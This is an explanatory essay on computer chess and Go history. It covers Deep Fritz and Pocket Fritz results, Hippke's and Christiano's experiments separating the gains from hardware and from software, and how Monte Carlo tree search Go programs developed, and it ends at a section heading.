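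Other sources give different figures for the speed. Lejeune (2020), in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?*, quotes a figure of 3.5 million from ChessBase's support staff, while Ajedrecista, in *Is there any official information about that on the Internet ?*, found web pages from the time that gave six million. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, recalled in Lejeune's thread that Deep Fritz gained nothing from using more than four of its eight processors.

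Kramnik had a better chance to prepare than Kasparov did in 1997. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, ChessBase had to freeze the program's code several months before the match and give Kramnik that version to practise against. Kasparov also drew two shorter matches with PC programs in 2003, 3–3 against Deep Junior and 2–2 against a version of Fritz on four 2.8 GHz processors.

Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006 and lost 4–2, with four draws and two losses (Müller 2020, *Historical riddle*). By the Elo formula, that score puts the program 120 points above Kramnik's 2,750, a performance rating of about 2,870. But Kramnik lost the second game by overlooking a mate in one, in a position that Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, describes as apparently drawn. A draw in that game would have made the match score 3½–2½ and the program's performance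 rating about 2,810.

Reports differ on which computer was used in Bonn. Friedel describes a Transtec server that searched 9.462 million positions a second, a figure from a photograph of the screen during play. Müller writes that it was a Fujitsu Siemens machine with one slow dual-core processor. The speed in the photograph fits a larger machine better, because a new home PC with a Core 2 Duo chip reached only 4.45 million positions a second on the Fritz benchmark in Coding Horror's *Chess*.

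Deep Fritz was not the best PC program of 2006, so the match overstates how much hardware the best software needed. *Rybka's immortal game* quotes Jeroen Noomen, who prepared the openings for the program Rybka, as saying that it scored 65% in about 650 test games against the single-processor version of Fritz 10, which corresponds to a lead of 108 rating points. At 60 points for each doubling of speed, Rybka could have equalled Fritz on hardware about a third as fast. Noomen had an interest in Rybka's reputation, and a lead over another program may not carry over fully to games against people.

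### Pocket Fritz 4

In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won the Mercosur Cup, a tournament in Buenos Aires, with nine wins and a draw. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz processor. Despite its name, the program used Hiarcs 13, an engine by the British programmer Mark Uniacke. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) both give a performance rating of 2,938, higher than any human player's official rating.

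That performance rating depends heavily on a single half-point. The ten opponents had an average rating of 2,427, and a score of 95% corresponds to a rating 512 points above theirs. If the program had drawn one of the games it won, its score would have been 90% and its performance rating about 2,810. A program rated 2,700 that drew a quarter of its games against these opponents would score 9½ or better about 13% of the time. The strongest opponent was rated 2,522, so the tournament could not show how the phone would have done against a champion.

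In the previous year's tournament, Pocket Fritz 3 scored six wins and four draws against a field with an average rating of 2,410, according to *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney*. That is a performance rating of roughly 2,650. Based on the two results, a phone probably played at strong grandmaster level by 2009, and possibly at champion strength.

| Year | Program and hardware | Positions per second | Result |
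|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, 480 chess chips | About 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, eight 900 MHz processors | 3–3.5 million | Drew 4–4 with Kramnik |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, small server | About 9.5 million | Beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, phone with a 528 MHz processor | Not given in the tournament reports | 9½/10 against an average of 2,427 |

### How PC programs needed fewer positions

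PC programs made up for their lower speed partly by skipping more of the search tree. One method is null-move pruning, which works because making a move is nearly always better than passing. Before searching a position fully, the program has the side to move pass and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still stands well enough to cause an alpha-beta cutoff, the program drops the branch, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. With six branches per ply, a test two plies shallower takes about 1/36 as much computation as the search it can replace.

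The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes a player's position worse. Zugzwang arises mostly in endgames with few pieces, so programs usually switch off null-move pruning there.

Late-move reductions save work among the remaining moves by searching those late in the ordering less deeply. If one of these moves scores better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth. Good move ordering makes these second searches rare.

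The screen photographed in Bonn shows how much such methods reduced the search. Deep Fritz had searched to 18 plies in 28 seconds, which at its displayed speed is about 265 million positions, so the number of positions grew by a factor of about 2.9 per ply. With the factor of 6 that Regan estimates for alpha-beta cutoffs alone, a search of the same number of positions would have reached only about 11 plies.

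Newer programs prune even more heavily. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, jkominek found that Stockfish 17.1 played equally well when searching to 10 plies or limited to 8,192 positions a move. Searching 10 plies would take about 48,000 positions at Fritz's rate of growth, and 60 million at a factor of 6 per ply. However, a ply in a modern program is worth less than one in Deep Blue, because many lines stop well short of the stated depth.

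A shortcut that saves time can also make a program miss good moves, and programmers need many games to find out whether it helps overall. A version that gains five Elo points should score 50.7% against the old one. If half the games are draws, testers need nearly 10,000 games before the random error falls to half of that 0.7-point gain. At several hours a game, that would take years on one computer.

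Developers therefore automate the games and play them fast. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish's developers run most of their tests at blitz speed or faster, with around 30 seconds per game. Ten thousand such games take about three and a half days on one processor, or less than an hour on a hundred. Developers can tune the weights of the evaluation function in the same way, keeping a new value only if the program wins more games with it. Forty changes worth five points each would add up to 200 points if their effects did not overlap.

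### Stockfish 8 and the 486

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how slow a computer running Stockfish 8 could be and still match Kasparov. The program dates from 2016 and has a hand-written evaluation function. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. He simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions searched, then used published benchmarks to convert these limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

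Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 MIPS. Intel introduced the 100 MHz version of its 486 processor, which reaches about 70 MIPS, in 1994. Hippke concluded that a desktop computer could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. He calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware would have been sufficient with better software.

Hippke estimated the overhang at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years, by comparing Stockfish 8 with older PC programs. The gap to Deep Blue is larger. By estimates based on Hsu's figures, Deep Blue did the equivalent of 0.4 to 8 trillion instructions a second, about 6,000 to 120,000 times 68 MIPS.

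In 2021, Hippke repeated the experiment but counted the positions searched, because MIPS is an unreliable guide to how fast a processor runs a chess program. He started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3,302 on an Athlon processor, where it searched about 17.5 million positions in an average of 22.5 seconds a move. He then halved the number of positions twelve times. After each halving, he played the new version against the previous one and subtracted the difference in rating.

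The first halving of the number of positions searched per move lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points, but the last lowered it by 335. The program was rated 3,205 when it searched 1.1 million positions a move and 1,903 when it searched 4,300. Hippke's chart from this experiment shows Stockfish 8 reaching Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the PC programs in use at the time reached it in about 2006.

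### What the table implies

Hippke's table alone implies a date of around 1993, not 1997. It gives a rating of 2,802 at 68,300 positions a move and 2,977 at 136,500, so by interpolation a rating of 2,850 needs about 83,000. At 22.5 seconds a move, that is about 3,700 positions a second. This speed falls between the 1,000 a second that Hippke lists for a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 and the 6,200 for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995.

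At three minutes a move, as in the Deep Blue match, about 460 positions a second would be enough. The 386 searched more than twice that many. The ratings below come from applying Hippke's table to the speeds he lists.

| Processor | Positions per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds a move | Rating at 180 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 2,980 | 3,205 |
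| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 3,250 | Over 3,300 |

The longer time is the better basis for comparison because Kasparov earned his rating at tournament speed, and the Swedish list, from which Hippke took the ratings of older PC programs, also allows three minutes a move. His chart compares old programs at three minutes a move with Stockfish 8 at 22.5 seconds, which understates the gain from software.

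Hippke says he matched speeds to years mainly from more recent computers, and that the speeds he gives for older years could be off by a factor of a few. A date of 1997 is therefore possible, but the benchmarks he lists suggest an earlier one.

### How far to trust the result

The largest uncertainty comes from comparing ratings on different scales. Stockfish's 3,302 comes from CCRL, Kasparov's 2,850 from FIDE and the older programs' ratings from the Swedish list. If the engine and human scales are misaligned by up to 200 points in either direction, champion-level play could require anywhere from 29,000 to 336,000 positions a move, or 160 to 1,900 positions a second at three minutes a move. The 386's speed is within that range, so it may or may not be fast enough, but the 75 MHz Pentium's speed is well above it.

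Hippke probably underestimated the slow versions, because each version played only a slightly faster or slower copy of itself, and self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences. If it exaggerated his differences as much as it did the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, a rating of 2,850 would require about 22,500 positions a move instead of 83,000. His measurements also contain random error, since he played only 100 games at some steps, but averaging the uneven steps around 2,850 hardly changes the result.

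Modern memory has the opposite effect. Chess programs store positions they have already searched to avoid searching them again, and Hippke kept the memory constant in his 2020 runs. Zenmastur (2020), in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, recalls a 486 workstation that could have had 64 MB, but Lejeune, in the same thread, puts the usual amount at 4 to 8 MB. Champion strength may not need much memory, however, since 83,000 positions at 16 bytes each take up only 1.3 MB. Old processors also handle Stockfish's 64-bit integers in 32-bit pieces, and Hippke thinks that code written for those processors could run faster, perhaps a few times faster.

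An independent test supports the figure of 83,000. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports more than 110,000 games at different search limits, some of them against Fruit, a leading program of 2005. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions a move to beat Fruit. This checks the result against a different program, but it again relies on an assumption about human strength, in this case that Fruit was equal to a top human player.

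In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, Kaufman based his estimate on play against people. He thought Stockfish searching to an average of 11.6 plies would be an even match in rapid games for strong grandmasters, though perhaps not the very best. If the relation jkominek found between depth and positions searched for Stockfish 17.1 also held for Kaufman's version, that depth would require roughly 15,000 to 30,000 positions a move.

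### Leela on a Pentium

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network. He estimated its rating at about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, and found that Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Leela lost more strength than Stockfish on slower hardware, especially without a graphics card. An old computer might also not have enough memory to run a large network.

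A factor of two is small compared with the differences between Deep Blue and later programs, but it covers only the compute used during play. Leela's developers had already trained its network on modern hardware, whereas Stockfish 8 had no network to train. A Pentium owner in the 1990s could have run a small network only if someone had been able to train one.

### Tests on real and simulated old machines

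A few enthusiasts have run Stockfish on old processors. *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* (2023) describes Stockfish 6 searching about 1,000 positions a second on a 75 MHz 486 with 12 MB of memory. Hippke lists the same speed for Stockfish 8 on a 33 MHz 386. The 386 should be several times slower, so at least one figure is probably wrong or reflects a different setup.

The lower speed for the 486 still supports Hippke's claim at a tournament pace. At three minutes a move and 1,000 positions a second, the computer would search 180,000 positions, about twice the 83,000 needed according to his table. At 22.5 seconds a move, it would fall about 300 points short. The video shows that the program runs on a 486, but not how strongly it plays there.

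Newer versions of Stockfish need to search even fewer positions. In an experiment described in *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025), Stockfish 17.1 played 100 games against Stockfish 1.0 at a speed meant to simulate about 100 positions a second. It won 43, drew 33 and lost 24, which the experimenter converts to a rating of about 2,900. With half the time, it scored 36 points, for a rating of about 2,750. It still reached good positions, but when short of time it often missed tactics two to four moves deep.

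The drop from hundreds of positions a second to about 100 overstates the reduction in compute. Stockfish 17.1 evaluates positions with a small neural network, and on the experimenter's computers it searched only 35% as many positions a second as Stockfish 6. The experimenter suggests that a 286, the processor generation before the 386, might reach 100 positions a second, but it would have far too little memory for the network.

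Petersen (2025), in *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?*, ran Stockfish 12 and 13 on an emulated Macintosh Quadra, a computer from the early 1990s, and limited them to 300 to 500 positions a second. They still beat strong dedicated chess computers. This is weaker evidence than a match against a program of known champion strength, since dedicated machines of that era were often much weaker.

Other programmers have tried to make the software smaller. Zhukov (2025), in the thread *The future of computer chess*, cites Minifish, an engine with a neural network that compresses to less than 64 KB, and ice4, which fits in 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3,151. Another contributor, Folkert van Heusden, reports that he could barely fit a network-based engine into 320 KB of working memory.

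Some chess programmers doubt that such results show progress in software alone. Christopher Whittington, who wrote chess programs for 8-bit computers, argues in the same thread that most of Stockfish's improvements became possible only because computers gained speed and memory. Thorsten Czub proposes a stricter test, in which a modern programmer would have to beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, an early-1990s chess computer with a 5 MHz processor, 64 KB of program storage and 8 KB of working memory. The Swedish list rates it at 1,950. Even ice4's rating does not meet this test, because CCRL measures strength at the speed of a modern desktop processor, however small the program is.

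## Old chess programs on new computers

Hippke slowed a modern program until it matched older ones. A year later, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) asked how well older programs would play on new computers, and offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing answer. He wanted to know how fast AI software might improve if research on it expanded greatly, and chose chess because it has an unusually long record with a consistent measure of strength.

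Christiano divided progress in computer chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to isolate because programmers write and tune their programs for the machines of their time. A method that helps only in very deep searches would have been little use on a home computer in 1995 but can add many rating points today.

### The two tests

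Christiano's first test runs the old program on a computer of its own time and reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. His second test runs the new program on a modern computer and increases the old program's compute until they are again equal. Both tests express the software gain as a factor of compute, but they measure it at different playing strengths. The made-up ratings below show how much the two factors can differ.

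| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| New program | 2,700 | 3,300 |

On the old computer, the new program leads by 300 points. Speed matters a lot at this level, so suppose the new program loses 150 points each time its compute is halved. After two halvings the programs are equal, so the software gain is a factor of 4. On the new computer, the new program leads by 500 points, and extra speed helps less. If the old program gains 50 points each time its compute is doubled, it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute, to match the new program.

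In the same ratings, software's share of the total 900-point rise depends on which upgrade is counted first. If the new program is counted first, software adds 300 points and hardware 600, so software's share is 33%. If the new computer is counted first, hardware adds 400 points and software 500, so software's share is 56%. There is no reason to prefer either order. The 200-point difference in software's contribution appears only when the new program runs on the new computer.

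Adaptation to faster machines could explain those 200 points, but the two factors would differ even without them. If the new program led by exactly 300 points on both computers, the old program would still need six doublings to catch up on the new computer, a factor of 64 instead of 4.

Real programs show a similar pattern. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek reports how much five versions of Stockfish gained each time he doubled the number of positions they could search per move. The largest gain from one doubling was 100 points for Stockfish 1.31 and 319 for Stockfish 16, which gained most when it searched very few positions. At those rates, halving the number of positions Stockfish 16 could search would erase a 300-point lead, but Stockfish 1.31 would need at least three doublings to make up a 300-point deficit.

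The first test may also understate progress, since few programmers still try to improve play on slow computers. Christiano therefore suggested using whichever modern program works best on a tiny machine with no more memory than the old computer. He would also exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluation terms if producing them took more compute than the old program's makers could have obtained. Otherwise, the test would count knowledge that came from large computers as programming progress.

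Most of these extras seem to matter little during play. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke estimates that today's seven-piece endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo points. More memory for stored positions adds only a few points to Stockfish's rating, and opening books have a small effect. Letting a program think during the opponent's turn helps about as much as giving it 30% more time.

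### Fritz and Rebel

For the first test, Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 matched Fritz's strength with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware cut the cost of playing at that strength by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at least 10, so by this measure software accounts for at most 36% of the combined saving.

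A team with chess software from 20 years in the future could thus have won the 1995 championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Software looks far more important at the 2015 level of play, because Christiano found that old programs basically cannot reach that level with any amount of compute. He and Hippke had not published a summary of the comparison when he gave these figures, so the factor of 50 is a rough estimate.

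Hippke wanted to use Fritz for the second test as well, but versions from before 2001 do not work with today's testing software. He instead used Rebel 6.0, which its author, Ed Schröder, had converted to the modern standard. Rebel lost 1,000 games on a modern computer, which suggests that the old program gained little from the faster machine but does not show by what factor software had improved.

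If the modern computer had cut Rebel's 1,129-point deficit to Stockfish 13 by 300 points, the Elo formula would have predicted about 17 draws in 1,000 games, but there were none. But the formula may be unreliable for such large gaps, and Rebel had to communicate through an adaptor that used up some of its time. Measuring the gap properly would have taken many more games. Hippke estimated that getting ten draws might take 15 days on a single core.

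### Stockfish 3 and Fruit

Hippke got a clearer result by comparing two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which were released about eight years apart. The comparison used a good processor from each period that cost less than about $1,000. Stockfish searched 10 million positions a second on the 2013 processor and 78 million on the 2021 one, a hardware gain of about 8 times. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three.

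The factor of 32 is close to the earlier estimate from CCRL ratings. Hippke measured it only in games of 30 seconds or less and assumed longer games would give a similar result. The comparison also breaks one of Christiano's rules, because Stockfish has used a neural network since version 12, so the factor includes the benefit of the compute used to train it.

Zhukov reported a more extreme result on a forum. Fruit 2.1, released in June 2005, played a development version of Stockfish from 29 April 2020, before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Both used one core of a 2020 computer, and Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time. Ronald de Man, another contributor, wrote that Fruit "got crushed".

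If the report is right, Fruit needs more than 1,000 times the compute to match Stockfish, at least when Stockfish plays extremely fast. That is at least ten doublings in 15 years, about the same pace as between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. De Man estimates that a single core became less than ten times faster over the same period. An informal match is weaker evidence than a series of tests at different time ratios, which would show the ratio at which the two programs are equally strong.

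| Programs compared | Strength held fixed | Software gain | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016) | Fritz in 1995 | About 50 times | Far more than 1,000 times, by cost |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | Stockfish 13 in fast games | 30–35 times | About 8 times |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) and Stockfish (April 2020) | Stockfish in extremely fast games | Over 1,000 times, by a forum report | Under 10 times per core |

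The hardware column mixes different measures. The Fritz figure measures the cost of a given amount of play, the Stockfish figure compares whole processors with all their cores, and the Fruit figure covers one core. The rows differ partly because of these choices and partly because the comparisons were made at different playing strengths.

### Why published shares disagree

Hippke concludes that software accounts for 50% to 70% of recent progress in computer chess. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That gain is half of the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on the CCRL rating list, and 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. He attributes the rest of each gap to software.

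This calculation seems to understate software's share, because both gaps come from games on equal hardware and so leave out the gain from faster computers. If Stockfish 3 first moved to the faster computer and Stockfish 13 then replaced it, the total rise would be 189 + 379 = 568 points, with 67% from software. With the self-test gap, the total would be 820 points, with 77% from software.

Grace looked at a longer period and several fields, and found that software contributed a smaller share of progress. In logic problems, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, software gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software accounted for between a third and a half of total progress. She warns that people tend to measure and report on problems where progress has been fast.

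Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware could explain about half of the gain, though the estimates varied widely. She also compared programs on equal hardware to check that software had improved at all. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than the later Rybka 4.1 and 256 points weaker than the leading version of Komodo.

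Grace also discusses an argument by the computer chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn. They noted that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware let them search, and they took this as support for the 200-point rule. Grace points out that their interpretation would mean software had contributed almost nothing in 11 years. More probably, each ply was worth less than 200 points and better software made up the difference.

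The same problem affects the regression by Thompson and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to the ratings and search speeds of 31 chess programs and estimated a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings, which left 12% for everything else, including software improvements unrelated to computing power.

That 12% is not software's share of progress. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute really adds *b* points, that better software adds *s* points a year, and that compute grows steadily by *g* powers of ten a year. Software then adds *s*/*g* points in the time it takes compute to grow tenfold. A regression that includes only compute will find a gain of

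*b* + *s*/*g*

points per tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs' compute grew by 38% a year, so *g* is 0.14 and a tenfold increase took about seven years. If compute were worth 120 points per tenfold increase and software added 17 points a year, the regression would give 120 + 17/0.14, or about 241. Software would be responsible for half of the rise, yet compute would appear to explain all of it.

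Thompson and colleagues tried to address this by comparing changes in ratings with changes in compute, rather than the ratings and compute themselves. The estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 to 93 points, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation. The standard error was 55 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 200. They note that this test is demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. The result is too imprecise to settle how much hardware contributed, but it casts doubt on the 242-point estimate.

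They also argue that compute must have caused much of the improvement, because experiments show that more compute helps and because buyers paid more and more for it. Both points support the view that hardware matters, but neither shows that a tenfold increase in compute is worth 242 points. They count the changes in algorithms needed to use extra compute as part of compute's contribution, whereas Christiano would have put these changes under adaptation.

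Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of chess compute because it depends on software as well as hardware. If a programmer rewrites a program to search twice as many positions per second on the same chip, its compute appears to double. If the programmer gives it a slower but better evaluation function, its compute appears to fall.

Kominek compared Stockfish versions at 65,536 positions a move and above, and found that software contributed much more than hardware speed. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years, so ten doublings represent 20 years of hardware progress. Because he limited the number of positions, his comparison leaves out how well a program manages its time. The work per position also changed by about a factor of two between versions. His result can be consistent with the Fritz comparison, in which hardware contributed more, because the two comparisons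 cover different programs, periods and strengths.

### Hardware that made better software possible

Christopher Whittington argues that even tests on equal hardware give software too much credit. Stockfish relies on large tables in memory, and it gathers a lot of information about a position in the first milliseconds of a search, which slower machines could not do. He compares this to using extra memory to extend an endgame table from ten pieces to eleven, and asks whether that is progress in software or in hardware.

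De Man replies in the same thread that he already had two gigabytes of memory in 2005, and that 512 megabytes would be more than enough for the Stockfish version that beat Fruit. That version would run well on the computers Fruit was designed for, so the memory objection is weak for progress since 2005, but it is stronger for the 8-bit machines of the 1980s. Whittington proposed a test with Stockfish limited to 64 KB of memory, a speed equivalent to 8 MHz and a hand-written evaluation function, and he would still bet on Stockfish to win.

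Both sides agree that hardware helped programmers develop better software. De Man credits the internet, which let programmers share ideas, and the ability to test each change in many fast games. He thinks anyone could now beat all the old programs on the hardware of their time by optimising the parameters of the best one. Srdja Matovic, another contributor, points out that such tuning requires plenty of modern hardware.

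Kominek adds that Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer cluster to improve a program that mostly runs on desktops, laptops and phones. They could not have produced today's version on phones alone. He thinks nobody can fully separate the contributions of hardware and software, because each made advances in the other possible.

The factors in the table above include only the compute used to choose moves, not this development work. Stockfish 13 can match Stockfish 3 with 1/32 of the compute per move partly because its developers had run years of test games. A player who downloads the program benefits from those games without having to run them, but a team trying to make the same progress from scratch would have to run its own tests.

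## Monte Carlo Go programs before deep learning

Go programmers had to replace their search method, whereas chess programmers kept improving theirs. Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) appeared in 2006, and by 2012 they could beat top professionals with a four-stone handicap. They made little further progress against professionals until AlphaGo, which added neural networks to MCTS, beat one without a handicap in October 2015.

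### Hand-written Go knowledge

Early Go programs had too many moves to search and no quick way to score a position, so programmers tried to compensate with expert knowledge. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, describe how programmers entered thousands of patterns by hand, covering openings, corner sequences and tactical tricks, which could take years. The Many Faces of Go ran small alpha-beta searches to decide whether each group of stones would survive, then used the results to score positions in a search of the whole board. GNU Go, a well-known program of this type, played at around 10 kyu according to Plaat, ten ranks below the lowest dan grade.

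Taiwan's Ing Foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat young trainee professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps. According to the results site computer-go.info, programs won with 17 stones in 1991, 13 in 1995 and 11 in 1997. Between 1998 and 2000 they played nine games with a nine-stone handicap and lost them all. The wins overstated the programs' strength, because the trainees had little experience of playing computers. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had studied the weaknesses of the program HandTalk, beat it in 1998 after giving it at least 17 stones.

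### How MCTS builds its tree

In 1993, the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program for the small 9×9 board that used almost no Go knowledge. It played many random games after each possible move and compared the average results. The program played better than chance but worse than the hand-written programs of the time.

Plain averaging can badly overrate a move that has only one good reply. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply out of 100. A random opponent will find it only 1% of the time, so the move looks excellent. MCTS corrects this by recording how each reply does. Once the correct reply has won a few games for the opponent, the search chooses it more often, and the first move's average falls. Coulom used this method in Crazy Stone, which won a computer tournament on the 9×9 board in 2006.

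In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, which adds an exploration bonus to each move's win rate. The bonus is *C*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of visits to the position and *n* is the number of those visits in which the move was played. Suppose a program has run 100 playouts on three moves, with *C* = 1.

| Move | Wins | Visits | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
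| A | 36 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program starts its next playout with move C, which has the highest score, and applies the same rule from the opponent's side to pick a reply. If the program loses the playout, C has 4 wins in 11 visits and a score of 1.01, still the highest. After four losses in a row, C's score would be 0.86, and the program would try B next. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high win rate from only a few visits may be luck.

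With *C* = 0.1, the program would have chosen move A at the start, because A would have scored 0.63 and move C 0.47. Plaat gives both 1 and 0.1 as typical values in Go programs. A larger constant makes the program use more of its compute to check moves that look bad.

### Getting more from each playout

A Go game starts with 361 possible moves, so 1,000 playouts spread evenly would test each move fewer than three times. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) gets more information from the same playouts. If a player makes a move at any later point in a playout, RAVE also counts the result towards playing that move now. Each side typically plays on about half the board's points in a playout, so 1,000 playouts would provide roughly 500 results for each first move.

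These extra results are less reliable, because a move that works late in the game may be a mistake now. The program therefore gives them the most weight when a move has few visits of its own, and less as visits accumulate. RAVE guides the early search so well that some programs performed best with the UCT constant set to zero.

Programmers also made the playouts less random. Gelly, Wang and colleagues describe in *MoGo* how their program checked the eight points around the previous move for small patterns that called for a reply. If any matched, it chose one of those points at random. Otherwise it chose any legal move. With 70,000 playouts a move, MoGo won 46.9% of its games against GNU Go when its playouts were fully random. By November 2006, improved playouts had raised this to 81%.

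By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 270 points from the same number of playouts. If doubling the playouts adds 100 points, random playouts would need to be nearly seven times as numerous to match the improved ones. The reduction in compute was smaller, since checking for patterns makes each playout slower.

Gelly and Silver describe another addition, which gave new positions in the tree a starting value from an evaluation function trained through self-play. With this addition and RAVE, MoGo became the first program to reach dan level on the 9×9 board.

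### Matches against professionals

In August 2008, MoGo beat the 8-dan professional Kim Myungwan on the full 19×19 board with a nine-stone handicap. It ran on the Dutch supercomputer Huygens. According to the MoGo Team, it used 25 nodes with 800 cores in total and a peak speed of nearly 15 trillion FLOP per second, but Computer-go.info lists 800 nodes with four cores each. The team's figures are consistent with a PR Newswire press release, which lists 3,328 cores and 60 trillion operations per second for the whole machine. Playouts mostly use integer operations, so the FLOP figure describes the hardware's capacity better than the computation MoGo did on it.

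Kim had been the stronger player in three fast games two days earlier. In September he gave MoGo a seven-stone handicap and beat it twice, although it again had 800 cores. In one of these games, MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 chasing stones it could not capture.

Also in September 2008, Crazy Stone, running on a computer with only eight cores, beat the 4-dan professional Kaori Aoba with an eight-stone handicap. The table shows some of the best results against professionals on the full board, but the programs also lost many games at the same handicaps.

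| Date | Program and hardware | Professional beaten | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo, 800 cores | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo, 640 cores | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| November 2010 | Zen, 26 cores | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 stones |
| May 2011 | Pachi, 40 cores | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones |
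| August 2011 | Zen, 26 cores | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen, 22 cores | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone, not given | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |

Zen beat Takemiya with five fewer handicap stones than MoGo had needed against Kim, and with 1/36 as many cores. Better software probably explains much of the difference, although these are single games and Zen's cores were newer.

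Programs did better on the 9×9 board. In August 2009, the University of Alberta's program Fuego, running on 80 cores, became the first to beat a top-ranked 9-dan professional on that board on even terms. Professionals remained stronger overall, and three of them won all six of their 9×9 games against Zen in November 2012.

Programs by then played as well as good amateurs on the full board without a handicap. The 2-dan amateur John Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 to settle a bet. In January 2012, he lost 3–1 to Zen, which ran on two six-core processors. But the German 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015.

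### More playouts and more machines

Grace cites two experiments that measured how much stronger MCTS programs become with more playouts. In 2008, Don Dailey tested MoGo and a weaker program, FatMan, at a series of levels, doubling the computation at each level. In 2011, Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly varied the playouts of their program Pachi and rated it in games against another program. In the middle of the range, each doubling added about 100 Elo points, so a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power. The gains were smaller at higher playout counts.

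Pachi gained less from extra computers when they did not share memory. A program can divide its playouts among many cores, but each playout is most useful when it can use the results of all earlier ones. On Huygens, each node built its own two trees and exchanged results with the others every 350 milliseconds. Between exchanges, nodes could repeat each other's work or keep exploring moves that another node had already found bad. The MoGo Team said that a supercomputer with fewer cores per node would have been less efficient for this reason.

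At 100 points per doubling, a program would be about 660 points stronger on 800 cores than on eight. Crazy Stone won on eight cores a month after MoGo won on 800, which suggests that the real benefit was smaller, although two games against different opponents are weak evidence.

Extra playouts also do little to correct a mistake that the playouts keep making. If random play usually misjudges a corner fight, averaging more random games gives a more precise but still wrong answer. *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments*, a study of MoGo's games in 2008, found that the program was weak in corners and strong in close fighting. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree* describes collections of positions that many MCTS programs misplayed, which researchers later built to test whether more simulations would help.

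### One rank a year

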